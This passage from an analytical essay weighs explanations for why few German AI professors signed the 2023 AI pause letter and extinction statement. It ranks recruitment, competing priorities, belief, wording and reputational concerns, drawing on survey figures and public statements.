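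Researchers also moved in the other direction, among them the Humboldt Professors. The high share of signatories in that group suggests that experience abroad, or the contacts that come with it, may make researchers more likely to sign, though three people are too few to establish this. Such a link would also support the recruitment explanation, since someone who has spent years at a foreign university is more likely to know a person collecting names.

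### The remedy, the wording and Elon Musk

Many researchers who worried about AI did not want to slow it down. Grace and colleagues asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make participants most optimistic about humanity's future, if every project changed speed equally. About 35 per cent chose slower progress, 38 per cent faster and 27 per cent the current speed. Nearly two thirds therefore did not favour a slowdown, even though the condition of equal change removed the fear that rivals would overtake whoever stopped, which should have made a pause easier to support.

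This is a good explanation for why someone would not sign the pause letter. In Germany, it fits the interview in which Urs Gasser shared the letter's central worry but rejected its remedy. It does not explain the missing signatures on the extinction statement, which contained no demands. If the remedy had been the main obstacle, the statement should have drawn many German signatures, but it drew only eight from AI professors.

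The word "extinction" may also have deterred some researchers. The experts in the Aachen study thought it far less likely that AI would destroy humanity than that people would lose control of it, so they might have been more willing to support a statement about loss of control. The Global Call for AI Red Lines of 2025 is a partial test of this. About as few professors of computer science or AI in Germany signed it as signed the extinction statement. Milder wording was evidently not enough, though the call also received less publicity.

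Concern for reputation is the hardest explanation to test. Von Wendt said he could understand people who distrusted Musk and Altman, who were building the systems they warned about and might be warning out of business interest or self-importance. But he found it arrogant of the commentator Sascha Lobo to call scientists who joined such warnings "useful idiots". A professor who expected to be called that in public might have kept quiet.

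Colleagues' opinions could have had the same effect. When Grace and colleagues asked to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55 per cent of participants answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The question was about people in general, and many participants may have been thinking of films and newspapers. But researchers who know that half their field attributes such fears to misunderstanding have a reason to hesitate before signing, whether or not they work in Germany.

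There is no confirmed case in Germany of a researcher who shared the worry but refused to sign the pause letter because of the other names on it. Kristian Kersting criticised Musk's part in the letter, but he also had substantive objections and never said that he would have signed without Musk. Gasser objected to the remedy, and Jessica Heesen to the companies' motives. People seldom admit to refusing because of who else signed, so the lack of testimony doesn't rule out this explanation.

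### How the explanations rank

Recruitment and ordinary inertia are the best-supported explanation for the small number of signatories. Together they explain why many researchers express concern but don't sign, and no other explanation also predicts clusters of signatories in a few departments. The evidence is indirect, and a list of the people the organisers contacted could disprove this explanation.

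The second explanation is that most researchers' attention was on other matters, as the professors' recommendations and the London survey both show. That explains why few went looking for a statement to sign. But signing took almost no effort, so other priorities can't have stopped anyone who was asked directly and agreed with the text.

Belief ranks third among the explanations, and only in a weaker form than people usually have in mind. Researchers in Germany may well think extinction within ten years very unlikely, but the evidence doesn't show that they worry less than researchers in Britain or North America. They would have to worry less for belief to explain the difference between the countries.

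The form of the texts helps explain why few signed the pause letter, but hardly explains why few signed the extinction statement. Funding and careers probably had some influence over the years by limiting how many people in Germany met the arguments through their work, but both are too indirect to explain what 300 established professors did in the summer of 2023. Reputation ranks last because evidence for it is lacking. It would rank higher if even a few professors said publicly that they had agreed with the extinction statement but did not sign it because of who else had.
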